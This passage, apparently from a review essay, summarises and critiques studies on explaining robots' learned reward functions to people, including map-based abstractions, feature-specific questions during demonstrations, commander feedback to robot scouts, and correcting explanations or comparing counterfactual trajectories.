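| Distortion and best demonstration | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |

A Spearman correlation measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises, with 1 or −1 indicating a perfectly consistent relationship. All of these correlations were significant at p < 0.001 except the one between complexity and workload in the Manhattan grid, which became significant when the researchers combined the two grids and accounted for some people reporting higher workload than others regardless of the task.

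A correlation of −0.97 is unusually high for human behaviour, probably in large part because people had the map in front of them while they ranked the squares. Anyone who read it carefully would reproduce its errors along with its correct values, so the score reflects the quality of the map at least as much as the reader's comprehension. Better maps clearly led to better rankings, but the rankings were still poor by this measure. A perfect ranking scores 1, and the researchers' fitted line for both grids, 0.35 − 0.92 × distortion, predicts only 0.35 for a map with no distortion.

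Luck can inflate the best-demonstration scores. Participants had to choose a shortest path, and a 5×5 grid has only 70 shortest paths between opposite corners. The line fitted to these scores is 1.02 − 2.19 × distortion. For the Manhattan grid with everything in one region, it predicts a score of about 0.52 for people who have learned nothing about where the reward is.

The fitted lines also give an idea of how much effort a simpler map could save. The line for workload is 79.8 + 33.5 × complexity. Going from the seven-region map above to the three-region one would lower the expected workload from about 165 to 127, while the expected feature-ranking score would fall only from 0.35 to 0.32. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that designers decide how much workload is acceptable, find the corresponding complexity, and then choose the map with the lowest distortion at that complexity. Designers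 would need more reliable numbers to do this, since the study aimed for as few as three responses per map in each grid.

Oddly, complexity was more clearly linked to workload in the random grid than in the Manhattan grid. Layout may explain this. Squares with similar rewards mostly form compact patches in the Manhattan grid but are scattered in the random grid, where each extra region makes the map more jumbled. The complexity formula counts only how many squares each region has, so two maps can have the same number of bits even if one is far harder to read.

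### The colour study

In the second study, the reward depended on colour. Participants saw a chart of 122 colours with a map of their values, then planned a route through a separate grid to collect the most valuable coloured samples. In one version, the reward rose smoothly with the amount of blue. In the other, the researchers cut the blue scale into eight bands and gave neighbouring bands very different rewards, so two almost identical shades could be worth 0.5 and −0.5. The researchers excluded two of the 47 people who completed this survey.

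The pattern was the same but weaker. Feature-ranking scores fell as distortion rose, with correlations of −0.47 for the smooth reward and −0.40 for the banded one. The correlations between complexity and workload were 0.24 and 0.18, and neither was significant until the researchers combined the data and allowed for individual differences. Distortion was not significantly related to best-demonstration scores, even in the combined data (p = 0.12).

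Besides lucky guesses, Sanneman and colleagues cite the task's layout as a reason for that last result. In the grid study, the map lay directly over the squares that people had to cross, but here they had to look up each sample's colour on the chart, find its value and apply it to the route. Similar shades may also have been hard to tell apart.

The workload figures support the idea that the extra step was demanding. The fitted line for the colour study starts at 156 for a map with no detail, nearly double the 80 in the grid study and almost as high as the figure for the seven-region grid map. The two studies used different participants and tasks, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests a designer might save people more effort by putting the explanation where they are already looking than by removing detail from it. In the warehouse, that could mean colouring the aisles on the manager's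 route map instead of listing penalties in a separate window.

In both studies, distortion and feature ranking were more closely linked when the reward varied smoothly. The researchers take this as some evidence that smooth reward functions are easier to abstract, though the difference was small in the colour study. A real robot's reward function may well change abruptly, for example at the boundary of a zone the robot must never enter.

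### From small grids to working robots

Both studies used small artificial tasks, and the method needs the reward for every possible input, which a working robot may not have. This is less of an obstacle for the loop in Transparent Value Alignment, because the reward function to be explained is the robot's own estimate, and software can look up its values. Listing every input is harder, because exact methods slow down considerably as a grid gets larger, and a factory floor with moving people has far more situations than a grid of 25 squares. Faster approximate methods exist, and Sanneman and colleagues expect that they could be combined with explanations, but these studies used the exact version.

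The straight lines may also mislead for the simplest explanations. Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond some point, simplifying an explanation further could increase workload. A manager who reads only "safety 4" might spend longer wondering what it covers than reading two separate penalties would take.

"Transparent Value Alignment" also mentions researchers who reject approximate explanations altogether. It replies that many systems currently offer no explanation at all, so an imperfect one still has practical value. That defence is reasonable when the aim is a general picture of what a robot is doing, but weaker when the aim is to find a mistake, because distortion is an average and can hide a large error in one square. Suppose a map of the 25 squares is exact except that it lumps one square together with ten others that are each worth a full point more. Its distortion is about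 0.04, the same as that of the three-region map in the table, whose errors are small and spread over most of the grid. But if the lower-valued square is the one where the robot has learned the wrong value, the first map hides the mistake its reader is looking for.

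## Whether explanations help people correct a robot

A manager who spots a wrong value in a robot's explanation still has to teach the robot the right one. Transparent Value Alignment predicts that seeing the mistake helps people do this, but the experiments by Sanneman and her colleagues described so far did not include that step. The prediction could fail even if everyone understood the explanations. A manager who knows that the robot undervalues close passes might still give a demonstration that fits several reward functions, or the robot might draw the wrong conclusion from a good demonstration.

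### Asking about a neglected feature

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested the prediction most directly, by having people teach a real robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. They start from the problem that demonstrations can leave a person's preferences unclear. For example, someone guiding the arm may concentrate on keeping the mug upright and pass a nearby laptop at widely varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether this person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the mug to think about it.

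The usual model of a demonstrator has a single number β for reliability. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own, so that the probability of a route ξ is proportional to

exp(β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂φ₂(ξ) + …)

where φ₁(ξ) is the total amount of the first feature along the route, w₁ is its weight and β₁ is how reliably the person attends to it. Only the product of β and w affects the probability. A manager with a penalty of 6 for close passes and an attention of 1/6 therefore drives just like one with a penalty of 1 and an attention of 1. If attention is zero, every penalty fits equally well.

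The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People who attend to a feature tend to keep it near the value they want, so it varies little. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who attend to each feature and others who ignore it, and record the typical variance in both cases. The robot then infers which set of neglected features best explains what it observed. Features that nobody cares about also vary widely, so a large language model can first remove those a typical person would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to a fork.

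The robot names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it assumes that the person ignored this feature the first time and focused mainly on it the second time.

In simulation, Merker and colleagues gave the robot ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones. Asking about the feature the method picked led to better rewards than asking about random features, and nearly matched the results of a robot that knew the right feature in advance. But the simulated teachers behaved exactly as the attention model assumes, so these results are weak evidence of how well the robot would diagnose a real person.

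The method would also work poorly in the warehouse example. The manager's night-time routes all have zero close passes, and the robot would take this lack of variation as a sign that the manager was paying careful attention to close passes. If the researchers had calibrated the method with simulations of equally empty aisles, the variance would be zero whether or not the demonstrator cared about close passes, so the robot would learn nothing from it.

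### Twelve people and a real arm

In the study, 12 participants each taught the arm under three conditions. In one, the robot just asked for a demonstration. In another, it first carried the mug along the route it currently rated best. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. In each condition, each person gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance from people and distance from the laptop, for a total of 216 demonstrations.

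The researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed initial set, learned a new reward function and used it to select trajectories. They then measured how much the true reward of the selected trajectories had changed, relative to the range of possible rewards.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward | Workload (NASA Task Load Index) | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
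| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current route | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature led to significantly better rewards than showing the route or giving no guidance (p < 0.001). The improvement was only about 2% of the scale, but the new demonstrations made the reward slightly worse in the other two conditions. Showing the route was no better than giving no guidance, and many participants who saw it misjudged which feature was the problem.

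The design of the main comparison favours the explanation in one respect. When the robot named a feature, the learning program assumed that the person had attended to it. Merker and colleagues reasonably left this assumption out of the other conditions, where people might have been thinking about any of the four features. But the conditions therefore differed both in what people heard and in how the robot learned from them.

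When the researchers treated the explanation condition's demonstrations like ordinary ones, the gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they applied the special weighting to every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183), though the trend still favoured the explanation. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, most of the measured gain seems to come from the robot having information about what the person was attending to.

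The demonstrations suggest why this knowledge matters. On average, people kept the arm hardly any farther from the laptop or the person after hearing an explanation. The clearer change was that they became less consistent in handling the features the robot had not mentioned. In the task about distance from people, for example, the spread in the arm's distance from the laptop was more than three times as large as with no guidance.

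The same thing could happen in the warehouse. Suppose the robot asks about close passes, and the manager responds by driving a roundabout 15-minute route that avoids everyone, although a clear 7-minute route exists. An ordinary learning program would treat the extra 8 minutes as evidence that time matters little. A program that takes into account that the manager was answering a question about close passes can largely disregard the extra time. Here the explanation helps the robot interpret the lesson, whereas Sanneman and Shah predicted that it would help the person choose a better one.

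Workload did not differ significantly between conditions. Merker and colleagues point out that people guided the same arm through the same task the same number of times, whatever the robot told them. They expect explanations to save effort by reducing the number of demonstrations needed, but the study fixed that number in advance.

Preferences were also divided. One participant who liked the explanation said it helped to know "exactly what [the robot] was unsure of". One who preferred to see the robot's route found it easier to make a small change to an existing movement than to start from scratch. Another preferred no guidance because knowing about the robot's confusion meant thinking harder about how to address it.

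The study also made the robot's job easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers chose the neglected feature themselves and the explanation was therefore always correct. A robot that named the wrong feature would misdirect the teacher and then learn from the teacher's response as though it were reliable. The researchers also told participants all four goals and judged the results by a reward function that weighted the goals equally. The study therefore tested how well people can teach goals they were given, which is easier than teaching preferences they have never put into words.

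### The scouts and their commander

An earlier experiment avoids the problem of different learning rules. For *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022), Yuan, Gao and colleagues built a computer game in which a human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares. The team's four goals are saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. Only the commander sees how important each goal is, as a percentage. The scouts start by assuming 25% for each.

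In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts assume that the commander is more likely to accept a proposal if it serves the true priorities:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · w · Δf))

Here w is the list of priorities and Δf is how much the proposal would add to each goal compared with leaving it out. Suppose a detour gains 2 units of resources and loses 1 unit of time, and β is 2. A commander who puts 70% of the weight on time and 10% on resources would reject it about 73% of the time. A commander with those two weights swapped would reject it about 7% of the time. A rejection is therefore about ten times as likely under the first set of priorities. Much like the robot in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen, the scouts also assume that the commander is trying to teach them, so they adjust their estimate further in the direction of the feedback.

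Yuan and colleagues compared three groups of 45 students. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also got a brief reason for each route, such as its being among the fastest available. The third got the brief reason plus a fuller explanation of the route's benefits and drawbacks and of how the scouts' estimate of the priorities was changing.

By the end of the game, the correlation between the scouts' estimated ranking of the goals and the true ranking was about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. For four goals with no ties, this would mean putting roughly 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs in the right order. From a quarter of the way through the game, the correlation was significantly higher in both groups with explanations than in the group without them. Since the scouts learned in the same way in all three groups, the difference must have come from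 the commanders' feedback. This is better evidence than the mug study provides that explanations change what people teach, and it comes from many more people. However, the researchers excluded 13 participants from these figures as statistical outliers.

The comparison between full and brief explanations is less encouraging for Transparent Value Alignment. Commanders who got full explanations were significantly better at estimating what the scouts believed than those who got brief ones. But their scouts did not learn significantly more, so there was no clear sign that their corrections were better. The commanders with full explanations also took longer to play the game, averaging 32 minutes compared with 23 for the brief group.

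Yuan and colleagues suggest that the commanders may have had either no attention left for the extra detail or no way to use it. With three yes-or-no answers per round, a commander has only eight possible responses and can often find the best one without knowing much about the scouts' beliefs. If the commanders had no way to use the detail, full explanations might be more useful to a warehouse manager, who can respond with any route in the building.

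The brief explanations may also have worked simply because they included whether a route was fast, which a line on a map doesn't show. Commanders could use that fact to judge the proposal even if they never thought about the scouts' values.

### Correcting the explanation itself

In both experiments, people responded to an explanation by judging or demonstrating behaviour. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proposed that people should correct the explanation directly. Their example is a self-driving car whose training data show drivers stopping for people walking dogs, but never include a dog alone. The car might learn to stop for people and dogs only when they are together. The training data cannot reveal this mistake, because a car with the right rule would behave the same way in every example.

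A human tester can expose this problem by asking the car to explain its reward in a situation it has already seen. The car reports how much each feature contributes, and a low number for dogs reveals it before the car meets a dog alone. If the tester rejects the explanation, the car gives another from a different reward function that also fits the data. The tester picks the better explanation, and the car discards reward functions whose explanations resemble the worse one.

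For linear rewards, Mahmud and colleagues show that each such choice halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices would rule out about 99% of them. The proof assumes that the explanations are random and the tester's choices are always correct. They also show that one fully correct explanation from the tester would leave only the correct possibility. But a full explanation of a linear reward is its list of weights, which the thesis assumes people often cannot supply.

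The method worked well in five small test domains. In one, the robot had never encountered lava during training. It scored −7.72 on average with ordinary learning and −2.50, the best possible result, with feedback on its explanations. Adding more training examples of the same kind did not help.

The type of explanation mattered a great deal, however, and a poor explanation can leave a robot worse off than no explanation. Saliency maps show how strongly each feature affects the reward but not in which direction. In the dog-walking domain, feedback on these maps lowered the average score from −4.19 to −15.6, because the car learned that dogs were important but not whether to stop for them.

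The results of these experiments are averages over 60 random variations with feedback based on the true reward, and no human participants are reported. The main tests used 64 comparisons of explanations for linear rewards and 256 for more complicated ones. A human tester would get tired and make mistakes long before the 256th. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, a later paper by the same researchers, allows the critic to be a person or a program and leaves guarantees for critics who make errors to future work.

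### Features that people do not share

All of these methods depend on features that a person can understand. A manager can correct "close pass: penalty 1" but would not know what to change in "feature 212: weight 0.3". *Tell me why* (2024), which presents another way of learning from human preferences and explanations, describes this dependence as a limitation of Mahmud and colleagues' approach. It applies equally to the loop in Transparent Value Alignment.

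Even a plain description can mislead. When the robot in the mug study expressed uncertainty about the distance to the laptop, some participants kept the arm as far away as they could. Others brought it closer than before, apparently to demonstrate a safe working distance. Both groups understood the words but taught the robot opposite things. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

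A more serious difficulty arises when the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed more than 100 papers on how robots represent their tasks, and argue that it is unrealistic to expect designers to list everything that might matter to people in advance. They propose measuring the match between the two sets of features as

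ψ = −min Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

where φ_R and φ_H are the robot's and the person's features in each situation. F is the linear conversion that best turns one into the other, and the minimum is over all such conversions. The last term subtracts a cost λ for each feature the robot uses, to discourage it from keeping irrelevant ones.

Suppose the manager minds only close passes from behind, because they startle people, while the robot counts all close passes alike. The robot counts a pass in front and a pass from behind as 1 each, while the manager counts the pass in front as 0 and the pass from behind as 1. The best conversion from the robot's count to the manager's multiplies it by 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 in each case. A robot that counted the two kinds separately would match the manager exactly, but it would need one more feature.

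Without that extra feature, the loop cannot fix the mistake. The explanation "close pass: penalty 6" looks right to the manager, and no demonstration can teach the robot to treat the two kinds of pass differently, because none of its weights distinguishes them. The language model in Merker and colleagues' method would not supply the missing feature, because it only removes features from a list.

Bobu and colleagues state the objection precisely but do not resolve it. Their formula requires the person's features, which are no easier to obtain than the person's weights. A robot could learn the features by asking people to label situations, but this takes effort, and the review concludes that better-structured representations always require more of it. Neural networks that map camera images directly to actions spare people from listing features, but they need large, varied training sets and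 may learn patterns unrelated to the task.

### Comparing two routes

Another response is to explain a reward without naming any features. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) does this by showing the user two short trajectories that start from the same situation, with the average reward for each. If a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, the user can guess that the reward function penalises swerving. This method works whether the reward function is a neural network or a list of weights.

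Comparing two clips could even reveal a missing feature. If the manager saw the robot pass in front of a worker in one clip and behind the worker in another, and both had the same reward, it would be obvious that the robot doesn't distinguish between them. But the algorithm that selects the pairs would tend to pass over this one. It scores candidates on six criteria, including how similar and how short the trajectories are. One of the most influential is how much their rewards differ, and a pair that wrongly receives equal rewards gets the lowest possible score on it.

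Wehner and colleagues did not test their explanations on people, and they call for a user study. Instead, they trained a second neural network to predict rewards from the explanations, using a simulated burning building in which an agent rescues people and fights the fire. After 800 explanations, the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most about 36% of the variation in rewards. Few users would look at 800 pairs of clips. The researchers also chose which concepts might matter and gave the network 46 ready-made features, such as the distance to the nearest person in danger, whereas a human viewer would have to identify those concepts alone.

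Some evidence from human participants supports a related technique. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2024) introduces a display that compares the outcome of an agent's chosen action with the outcome of an alternative. Participants understood the agent's preferences significantly better when the researchers combined this display with a breakdown of the expected reward by type. The breakdown needs reward types that people can recognise, so the combination is most useful when someone has already named the things the agent is rewarded for.
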